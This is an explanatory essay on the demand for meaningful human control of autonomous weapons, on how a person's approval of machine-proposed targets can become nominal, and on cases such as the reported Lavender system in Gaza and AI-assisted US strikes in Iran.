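# Nominal Human Approval and the Demand for Meaningful Human Control of Weapons

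## Who approves an attack, and the promise of a human in the loop

Meaningful human control is a standard that campaigners, scholars and many governments want international law to set for weapons that can choose their own targets. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO) that works on the harm weapons do to civilians, put the phrase forward in 2013. At the time, governments were assuring critics that a person would stay "in the loop" whenever such a weapon fired. Article 36 replied that a government could keep this promise and change very little, because the person might approve whatever the machine proposed. Critics call this nominal or rubber-stamp approval, because the person formally approves the attack without exercising their own judgement.

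Diplomats in Geneva have since spent more than a decade discussing the demand for something better than nominal approval. In November 2026, states still could not agree to open negotiations on binding rules. To follow the argument, it helps to know at which points in an attack a person can give approval, and why it matters under the law of war who gives it.

### From detection to impact

A strike might begin with a drone patrolling a road behind an enemy's front line. Its cameras and infra-red sensors detect a vehicle under some trees. A person or program has to work out whether it is an ordinary lorry or one carrying a rocket launcher. Intelligence staff then fix its position, follow it, and compare it with the day's other possible targets, since an air force rarely has enough missiles to strike everything it finds. They choose a weapon and estimate who else might die. A commander approves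 or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, an operator releases the missile and, with some types, can still steer it away in the last seconds of flight. Afterwards analysts study the footage to judge what the missile hit.

A person can approve or stop the attack when the vehicle is added to a target list, when a commander reviews the strike, when an operator releases the weapon, and sometimes until just before impact. Governments that speak of a human in the loop usually mean the commander's approval or the operator's release.

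Software has meanwhile moved into the earlier steps, partly because there is so much material to review. In July 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, reported that one American intelligence agency held over 25 million minutes of video, or more than 47 years of continuous footage. Bobillier excerpts the report in a case study for the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Programs now search such material for vehicles and people, combine it with other intelligence, and rank the results by priority. A decision-support system is software of this kind that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. It does not fire weapons, but it shapes what the approving officer sees. An officer who receives ten candidates out of ten thousand cannot easily tell how the software eliminated the other 9,990.

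Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon also takes over the last steps, selecting and striking targets without further human action. Christof Heyns, the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, used a definition to this effect in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). He noted that the US Department of Defense and its critics at Human Rights Watch both accepted it, and his report became an early reference point for the debate. He cautioned that "autonomous" implies nothing like free will. The word distinguishes systems that have to cope with an open environment from automatic machines, such as household appliances, that work in a structured and predictable one.

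A weapon with a human in the loop cannot strike until a person authorises the attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the weapon and can stop an attack, but the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing.

Heyns's survey of weapons in 2013 shows that many intermediate cases already existed. Taranis, a British prototype combat drone, could search for and locate enemies by itself but could engage a target only when mission command authorised it. The guard robots that Samsung Techwin built for the border between North and South Korea detected people by infra-red; humans operated them, though they also had an "automatic mode". The American Phalanx gun detected, tracked and engaged missiles and aircraft that threatened a ship. Israel's Harpy, a "fire-and-forget" weapon, searched for radar emitters and destroyed them, but a person still decided to launch it. Heyns called this the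 "wider loop", in which people set the goals of an autonomous weapon and decide when to switch it on, and the machine turns those goals into particular strikes.

Heyns was also sceptical of the human on the loop. He wrote that a supervisor may have the formal power to override the machine but be unable to use it, because the machine decides in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind its decision. He concluded that such a person is out of the loop and that the weapon is effectively autonomous. He did not extend this reasoning to the person in the loop, whose authorisation the weapon has to wait for, and whom he treated as a real decision-maker.

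### Three duties in every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, imposes three duties that apply to any decision to strike. Much of their modern wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct force at fighters and military objects and to spare civilians. In one of Heyns's hard cases, an attacker has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Sensors can easily detect the metal, but judging what the man is doing with it depends on context and intention. In insurgencies, where fighters wear no uniform, conduct is often the only clue to whether someone is a fighter.

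Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose an ammunition lorry stands beside a block of flats. Destroying it may be lawful an hour before it supplies an assault but unlawful a day later, when the assault is over, even though the lorry, the flats and the residents are the same. Heyns observed that a target's value changes constantly with the course of the conflict.

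Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take beforehand, where feasible: verifying the target, choosing the means and timing that will do least harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. For example, a commander who could destroy a bridge equally well at noon or at three in the morning should choose the time when nobody is crossing it.

The drafters wrote these duties for people. Additional Protocol I places the main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Heyns wrote that the prevailing interpretations of proportionality rely on common sense, good faith and the standard of a reasonable military commander, and he left open how far a computer program could apply them. Responsibility is another reason for human control. A court can punish an officer but cannot hold a robot to account in any recognisable way, because a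 robot has no moral agency. Heyns considered whether programmers, manufacturers, commanders or political leaders could answer in its place, and found difficulties with the main candidates. A commander, for instance, is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known that it was coming, and Heyns was unsure whether commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough to meet that test.

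The philosopher Peter Asaro inferred that IHL implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force, so the law already forbids handing that decision to a machine. Heyns reported his argument with some sympathy, but the inference is open to doubt. The drafters of 1977 had only human decision-makers to write for, so the fact that they addressed people does not show that they meant to rule out machines.

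There are also arguments for autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Robots do not act out of panic or revenge, and Heyns granted that a frightened soldier may immediately shoot at an unknown figure, while a robot could move closer and hold its fire until someone fired on it. Some lawyers argued that if robots complied with the law better than soldiers, armed forces might have an obligation to use them. Heyns thought that autonomous weapons could meet the legal standard in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where they only returned fire, but would fail it in others.

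His deeper objection applied even if robots saved lives on average. He wrote that a human being somewhere has to take the decision to kill and take responsibility for it, and that delegating the decision removes "a moment of deliberation" in cases where there might have been time for one. On this view, a human decision is valuable partly because of the deliberation that goes into it. Requiring deliberation is more demanding than requiring a human signature, and Heyns did not spell out how anyone would check for it.

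### The forums and the organisations

Diplomats have dealt with the subject mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States, decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them. Between 2024 and 2026, the GGE drafted elements of possible rules, and its chair circulated successive versions as a "rolling text". The group adopted its final report in September 2026, and the parties discussed what to do next at a review conference that November. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report, according to *Russia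 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Outside the Geneva talks, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, has done the most to keep up the pressure. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition in its early years. The ICRC, which has a special role as guardian of IHL, also takes part in the talks.

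The organization Article 36 is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct these reviews themselves and need not publish the outcome, so the safeguard depends, as Heyns put it, on their good faith. The United States never joined the protocol but has its own formal review process.

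### The debate in 2012 and 2013

The organisation first intervened on the subject on 5 March 2012, when three of its members, Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes, called for a ban on autonomous armed robots. Their statement, which Bobillier reprints in part, compared these robots to landmines. A mine responds with force to the pressure of a foot, and an armed robot would respond with force to another signal, perhaps a shape on an infra-red sensor. The robot may be far more complex, but in both cases the violence follows automatically, and the three called this "killing by machine". They were troubled by the absence of a person at the moment of violence and did not address the quality of human approval.

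Military planners described their aims in milder terms. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote four months later that the true value of unmanned systems was in extending human capability, not directly replacing people, and that autonomy would free humans for more complex decisions. But in the same report, the task force envisioned systems to which a commander could delegate "specific cognitive functions" during a mission, and it did not specify which functions the commander should keep.

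The subject reached a wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a report that asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that act as a check on the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

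In his report dated 9 April 2013, Heyns asked each state to declare a moratorium, rather than a ban, while an expert panel worked out a common policy. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April under a steering committee of nine NGOs, according to *Consensus*, the campaign's account of its first months. When Heyns presented his findings to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May, states discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum for the first time, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. In November the matter passed to the CCW, where, by the count in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold the first expert meeting in May 2014.

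Governments responded to the criticism with reassurances. Heyns reported that those able to build autonomous weapons had indicated that they did not currently envisage using them, and the British government had pledged in March 2013 that its weapons would remain under human control. Heyns gave such statements little weight. Armed forces had at first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and had ruled out offensive use because of the consequences they foresaw. In both cases they dropped that restriction once the technology offered an advantage over an enemy.

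He doubted whether governments would keep their promise. He said less about what the promise meant, and critics and officials described it in much the same terms. In a 2013 letter to the American ambassador to the Human Rights Council, Human Rights Watch asked for a treaty under which decisions to use lethal force against people "must always be made by a human being". In a statement that the legal website Lawfare reproduced, Heyns himself contrasted autonomous robots with existing drones, which still had a human in the loop "who takes the decision to use lethal force".

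Two officers might each authorise a strike on the lorry under the trees. One has watched the footage for twenty minutes, asked who lives in the nearest house and sent back an earlier request. The other has pressed a key because a box on the screen turned green, as it had forty times that day. Both are in the loop. A government that employed only officers of the second kind could truthfully give the assurance of 2013, so people may not learn from a promise of human approval what the human will do before each strike.

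## When a person's approval of an attack is only nominal

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memorandum for diplomats at the CCW, describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop, because the weapon does nothing until the person presses the button. But if an engineer wired the light directly to the weapon, it would strike the same targets without the person.

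The memorandum discussed the case in half a sentence, concluding only that having someone in the loop does not in itself ensure meaningful control. In an updated version for the CCW's May 2014 expert meeting, Article 36 asked for control that was "meaningful not formulaic".

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, had described a similar case a year earlier. He imagined a poorly trained person who watches a stream of designated targets on a screen and presses a button to authorise each strike. Without time to deliberate or the relevant information, he wrote, such a person "may be no better than an automaton". He concluded that human involvement in a lethal decision is necessary but not sufficient. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) accepted this, although they thought some campaigners were asking for too much. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for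 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, they gave a version of the case with a light bulb and agreed that human control in it is "far from meaningful".

### The two premises

In April 2016 Article 36 built the case into an argument, in a background paper by Richard Moyes called *Key elements of meaningful human control*. The same two premises open Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, which Moyes wrote with the Oxford researcher Heather Roff for the same meeting in Geneva:

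1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
2. A person who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

Article 36 inferred that the use of force needs some human control and that this control must be substantial. It used the word "meaningful" to mark the threshold.

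The inference is a little loose. The premise about machines concerns weapons with no human control at all, and a button press is arguably some control, since the weapon won't fire without it. The conclusion also requires assuming that people object to the fully automatic weapon because nobody judges whether the strike is right, and not merely because nobody touches the controls. Most people who dislike the idea of a machine killing by itself would probably accept that assumption, but a government that wanted the human mainly as an emergency stop, or as someone to blame, could reject it. The premise is also a report of opinion with no supporting argument, much like the 2013 memorandum's statement that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting back.

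Article 36 acknowledged that the premises leave much undecided. They do not define what makes control meaningful, or how far a person may be from the strike in distance or time. They do not show that every autonomous weapon lacks human control, because a commander who activates one over a small area she knows well may have judged the attack carefully. They also do not show that clarity and awareness are enough, since a person can understand exactly what is about to happen and be unable to stop it. Article 36 separately set out what control would have to include, such as accurate information and timely action.

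### What makes an approval nominal

An approval is nominal when the weapon has to wait for a person's answer, but that person would have given the same answer whatever the target was. The test is whether she would have refused if the target had been wrong, meaning one she may not lawfully strike, for example because the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank or because too many civilians live next door. The person at the fire button fails this test because she would have pressed it even if the light had come on for a school bus.

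Every officer misses some errors, so one miss does not show whether she is exercising judgement. A better test is how many wrong targets she would have stopped across a range of cases where she could have discovered the fault from the information she had. She is exercising judgement if she would have stopped most of them and not if she would have stopped none, and many real operators probably fall somewhere between. An officer can also exercise judgement without rejecting anything, as when she examines forty sound proposals and approves them all.

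### Changing one feature at a time

If the operator gets a camera picture along with the light, looks at it, and would stop the attack if she saw a school bus, her approval is no longer nominal with regard to that mistake. She may still have no idea who lives in the nearest house, in which case she judges what the target is but approves the attack without judging whether it is proportionate. Article 36's 2014 memorandum therefore asked for information about the target, its surroundings and the physical effects of the weapon. Showing her the software's confidence score would help much less, because it adds little to the light.

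If the operator sees the picture for only half a second, she formally has the information but cannot use it. No fixed number of seconds separates nominal approval from real approval, though. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and a soldier entering a room only a fraction of a second, yet few people would call those decisions nominal. The operator has enough time if she can finish a check that might change her answer. She may recognise a bus in two seconds, but finding out whether a family has moved back into a building could take all afternoon.

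She also has to understand the system. If the software draws a red outline around a vehicle, she needs to know whether red means "this has the shape of a rocket launcher" or "this has a hot engine". If it means a hot engine, she should watch for tractors. In a 2016 paper, Article 36 asked that commanders know which kinds of object a weapon will treat as a target, including objects they do not intend to hit. An operator who knows this can tell where to expect mistakes.

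An operator may have the information, time and understanding she needs to judge a target, yet be unable in practice to refuse it. Her superiors may punish refusal, or the software may send each rejected target back until she accepts it. She may see clearly that the target is wrong and approve it anyway. Her approval is then nominal because her judgement, though sound, has no effect on the strike. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes this lack of authority from a lack of influence, where the operator has the authority to override anything but her choices hardly change the outcomes because of how the machine or the environment behaves.

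The more requests a person has to review, the less time and attention each one gets. An eight-hour shift allows twelve minutes per request for 40 requests, but only ten seconds per request for 2,880. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which is about AI generally rather than weapons, observes that approval of each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

An operator who has the facts, the time and the authority might still not use them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control and intentions depend more on the person than on the equipment, and the fire-button case does not address them.

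Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people who were free to disagree with a machine often deferred to it. They had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online play drone operators. In each of twelve rounds, participants watched eight images flash past, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to identify which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, yet when it disagreed they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot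 disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

These participants still used some judgement, since they gave up correct answers less readily than incorrect ones, so they were not quite pressing a button on a signal. The researchers also did not design the task to resemble real targeting, and the participants had little to rely on except their memory of an image shown for 650 milliseconds.

### Mistakes, instruments and earlier approvals

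The outcome of a single strike is very weak evidence of the quality of the approval. An officer may study the footage, ask the right questions and still approve a strike on a civilian lorry that the enemy has painted to look like a military one. Her approval may look nominal from outside, but she has made an honest mistake. She would have refused other wrong targets, and this one too if the paint had been less convincing. Conversely, someone whose approval is only nominal will mostly authorise strikes on valid targets if the machine is fairly good.

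Trust in an instrument is hard to tell apart from nominal approval. In combat beyond visual range, a pilot fires at an aircraft she cannot see, relying only on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre nevertheless hold that she has meaningful control, because she combines the sensor data with what she knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether the engagement is lawful. She knows what the radar measures and roughly when it goes wrong. If it showed a hostile fighter flying an airliner's usual route at an airliner's speed, she would hesitate. Roff and Moyes accept that a person's confidence in information may rest on the source's past reliability, but they warn that over-confidence in a system can bias judgement. Reliance becomes nominal approval when no reading, however odd, would make the operator stop.

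A pilot who bombs a fixed target on a planned mission may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff and commanders assessed it days before. Her decision to release the bomb adds little human judgement, but the attack as a whole does not lack it. Horowitz and Scharre write that people in such a chain may rely on one another's decisions, but that this "does not mean blind trust". The arrangement works if somebody judged this particular target earlier and the facts have not changed much since. It fails when the pilot assumes that the commander checked, the commander assumes that the analyst checked, and the analyst accepted whatever the software proposed. Each can then point to someone else's approval, although nobody has judged the target. Article 36 accepted in its 2016 paper that information may come from many people and systems, but insisted that it must come together at some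 point so that someone can make an informed judgement.

### A hundred proposed targets

Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are valid and 10 are wrong, and three operators receive the same list. The first approves everything. The second refuses one proposal in ten at random, perhaps because her superiors have told her that an operator who never refuses looks careless. The third examines each case and approves 95% of the valid targets and 30% of the wrong ones. The table gives the average results.

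| Operator | Refusals | Valid targets struck | Wrong targets struck | Wrong share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Refuses 10% at random | 10 | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Approves 95% of valid and 30% of wrong targets | 11.5 | 85.5 | 3 | about 3.4% |

On average, the random refuser prevents one wrong strike, but only because she prevents a tenth of all strikes, and the share of wrong targets among those hit is the same as it would have been without her. An inspector who looked only at how often operators refuse would see 10 refusals in one file and 11 or 12 in another, and could not tell which operator had exercised judgement. The inspector needs to know whether the operator refuses wrong targets more often than valid ones, which requires someone to find out independently which targets were wrong.

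Psychologists describe the same difference with signal detection theory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how overseers assess AI recommendations, explains that the theory separates sensitivity, which is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects something. The usual measure of sensitivity is

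d′ = z(share of wrong proposals refused) − z(share of valid proposals refused),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the careful operator this is z(0.70) − z(0.05), or about 2.2. For the random refuser it is z(0.10) − z(0.10), which is zero. If a scandal frightened her into refusing half of all proposals, she would have changed her criterion and her sensitivity would still be zero.

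A measure of a person's influence can fail to detect nominal approval. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, score the human's share in an engagement as H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is whether the weapon engages, Y is the machine's classification, and H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is the proportion of uncertainty about the engagement that remains once the machine's classification is known. An operator who presses the fire button whenever the machine labels a target scores 0, because no uncertainty remains. If the machine labels half of the objects it detects as targets, an operator who refuses one labelled target in ten at random, and never attacks the other objects, scores about 0.24. An expert who examined every case and agreed with an excellent machine each time would score 0. The score measures how much a person changes the result, which is useful,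 but whether her approval is nominal depends on whether she would change the result for a reason.

People often don't follow good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some participants may simply have been sure of their first answer.

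Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education makes officers less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. But training cannot fully explain why their participants deferred less than those in Holbrook's experiments, because even the untrained public deferred far less. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, participants could check the advice by comparing the picture with a guide. An operator who can check a proposal seems much better able to resist a bad one than an operator who can only remember or guess.

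### If the light is more reliable than the person

All this assumes that the operator's judgement is worth having. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers often build AI systems in the hope of getting better decisions than human experts make. Suppose the machine in the example improves until only one of its 100 proposals is wrong, while the careful operator stays the same. She now prevents 0.7 wrong strikes on average and refuses about five valid targets. That is about seven mistaken refusals for each correct one, compared with 4.5 for every 7 correct ones with the weaker machine. Her refusals still reduce the wrong share of strikes from 1% to about 0.3%, but one of the launchers she spares may fire on a town that night. If the machine gets good enough, she may do better to approve a strike whenever the light comes on.

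In Douer and Meyer's model, too, a rational operator who knows that a system is reliable should need less evidence before engaging a target it has flagged. Human intervention can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

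This objection is strong, but it does not refute the premise about the fire button. That premise is about what counts as control, and giving up control can be reasonable. A passenger who sleeps through a flight has good reasons to trust the pilot, but is not flying the aircraft. If the light really is better than the operator, that casts doubt on the conclusion that a machine may not apply force without human control. A government convinced of its machine's reliability could openly argue against that conclusion, but it could not fairly say that the person pressing the button is in control.

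The objection also changes the case slightly. A person with no information except the light does not know that the light is reliable. Once she knows its record, she has some further information, and she or the people who tested the system have made a judgement about the light, though not yet about this target.

Article 36's main reply is legal. Its 2016 paper argued that a machine only carries out a process, and that the commander who anticipates what it will do is the one applying legal rules. Additional Protocol I gives the duty of precautions to people, and in Article 36's view the claim that programmers can build the necessary legal judgement into a machine is "an abrogation of human legal agency". Asaro similarly held that the law imposes a duty to consider the possible loss of life, rather than to make a particular calculation. This reply holds whatever the machine's error rate, but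 it shows only that somebody must judge, not necessarily the operator who presses the button. If her commander has studied the system's record and the area, and has judged that the light is the best available way to verify targets there, the commander may have met the duty for both of them.

A reliability figure also doesn't specify what the light reliably detects. The 2013 memorandum discussed sensor-fused weapons, which search an area for a pattern such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match too. Even a perfect detector of military vehicles would not settle whether an attack was lawful, because that depends on the circumstances, as with the ammunition lorry beside the flats. Roff and Moyes add that predictability depends on the setting as well as the technology, so a record earned in open desert may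 be a poor guide to performance in a city. This reply is strong when the light signals only a matched pattern, but it weakens as software takes in more of the surroundings. Article 36 was careful not to rest its legal argument on what machines could or could not do.

The reply from moral agency, like Heyns's objection to delegating the decision to kill, applies however well the machine performs. Asaro separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them. Horowitz and Scharre report the view that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is itself a moral judgement, which people should therefore make. If the machine does make fewer errors, some people will die so that a human can deliberate, and their families could reasonably ask what the deliberation was for. Even someone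 who accepts those deaths has no reason to defend an arrangement in which a person merely presses the fire button, because that person does not deliberate either.

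## How a nominal operator can serve as cover for a machine's decision

A government whose weapons struck without anyone's approval would have to explain how the software recognised its targets, how often it was wrong, and who had decided that this was good enough. If the government puts a person at the fire button, it can avoid much of this explanation by saying that a human decided. Some critics therefore hold that nominal approval can be worse than openly having none, because it makes the absence of human judgement harder to notice.

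Their argument has four steps:

1. A law or military policy requires a human decision before each attack.
2. An armed force complies by having a person authorise whatever the software proposes.
3. The log of the attack then contains a human decision, with a name and a time.
4. Investigators examine that decision, and nobody asks about the software, the target profile (the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a valid target) or the order to work fast.

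Suppose a missile destroys a school bus, and the log shows that Captain Lewis approved target 217 at 02:14. Investigators will ask why she approved it. She had eight seconds to decide, and they may conclude that she was careless. They may never get to the engineer who tested the software on roads without buses, or the colonel who ordered 300 approvals a night. Without her approval in the log, they would have to start with the engineer and the colonel.

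Article 36 anticipated part of this in 2016. It expected investigators to start from the moment a person judged the situation and activated the weapon, even if they later traced the fault to a malfunction or bad information. It therefore wanted accountability to extend beyond the commander to the wider system that produces the technology and the information. Investigators who start with the approver can still look further, so the fourth step does not follow from the other three alone. It also requires an army, a court or a public that is satisfied once a person has been named.

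### Compliance, blame and disowned choices

An approver's presence can formally satisfy a rule requiring human approval, however little time she spends on each attack. A book published in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." described people as a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) identifies the author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He proposed a machine that could produce tens of thousands of targets, with humans still deciding whether to attack. To keep humans deciding at that scale, an army must either find many more approvers or spend less time on each target.

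The approver can also take the blame for the errors of a system she barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief suspected that Uber would not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been off.

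*Bad, mad, and cooked (2022)* applies the idea of a moral crumple zone to soldiers who work with AI, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI (2023)* adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. But Elish does not think that every automated system produces one. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The faults had come to light slowly, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. A person with only a light and a button might escape blame for the same reason. An operator with a picture on her screen and a formal right to refuse is more exposed to blame, even if she never had time to look at the picture.

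Commanders and designers can use the approver to disown a choice even when nothing goes wrong. They decide in advance the confidence level at which the software proposes a target, how many civilians may die, and how many proposals one person reviews in a shift. If anyone objects to a strike, the commanders and designers can point out that someone else approved it.

Elish found a similar arrangement in aviation, where American certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. So when Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. A designer who describes a targeting program's output as only a suggestion gets the same protection, because any wrong target is then counted as the mistake of the person who accepted it.

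### The Lavender investigation

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli army had relied heavily on a program called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. They cited six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. As the officers described it, Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. It learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

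According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's results by hand about two weeks into the war and found that it had identified a person's affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

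B.'s check could catch Lavender's mistakes only when the person marked was a woman. He said that most of the mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. B. would have approved all of those targets, so his approval was nominal for every man whom Lavender marked wrongly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

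An estimate of civilian harm followed, but the officers said that the army had largely decided in advance how much harm to accept. During the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing those deaths against the military advantage in each case. B. recalled that the limit later fell to five and then rose again. If this is accurate, the second check also added little judgement about any particular house.

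The 10% error rate comes from the officers' description of one sample, and it covers the people the software marked, not the people the air force killed. The rate may also have changed. B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran out, and that the software began to propose police officers and civil defence workers under a broader definition of a militant. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

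Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and that the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. openly made the argument from reliability, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Other testimony fits the cover argument better. B. described superiors shouting for more targets, and another source said that he had once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

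### The army's reply and what has come out since

The Israeli military rejected the report. In its statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It also said it assessed expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

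A longer statement by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF 2024, updated 19 October 2026) describes the procedure. An analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Analysts may not rely solely on Lavender or on Habsora ("the Gospel"), a program that suggests buildings and other objects for them to investigate.

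The officers describe Lavender as a program that rates people, while the army describes it as a database that organises information. Their accounts conflict less directly over human approval, because the officers describe what they did and the army mostly describes what its procedures require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the accounts "at least partially consonant" and asked what happens after the machine's first pass. A rule requiring independent examination cannot settle that question, because the argument that a nominal operator provides cover assumes that such a rule exists. The testimony of six people also does not show how every targeting team worked.

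The army has since confirmed that both programs exist and that its analysts use them. It has not confirmed the 20 seconds, the error rate or the fixed limits on civilian deaths, which remain allegations. The Guardian's early coverage adds little independent support because, as Fortune (2024) noted, +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper. Some earlier evidence comes from Middle East Eye, which, according to The Conversation, reported in 2023 that an Israeli intelligence official called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

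Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding makes careful review more important, but it does not show how much review took place. Nobody has publicly established how many people died because an officer approved a name that Lavender had wrongly marked. The officers told +972 that, by the time they spoke, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

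### American strikes in Iran

The largest recent case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that draws on data from satellites, drones and other sources. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. It cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

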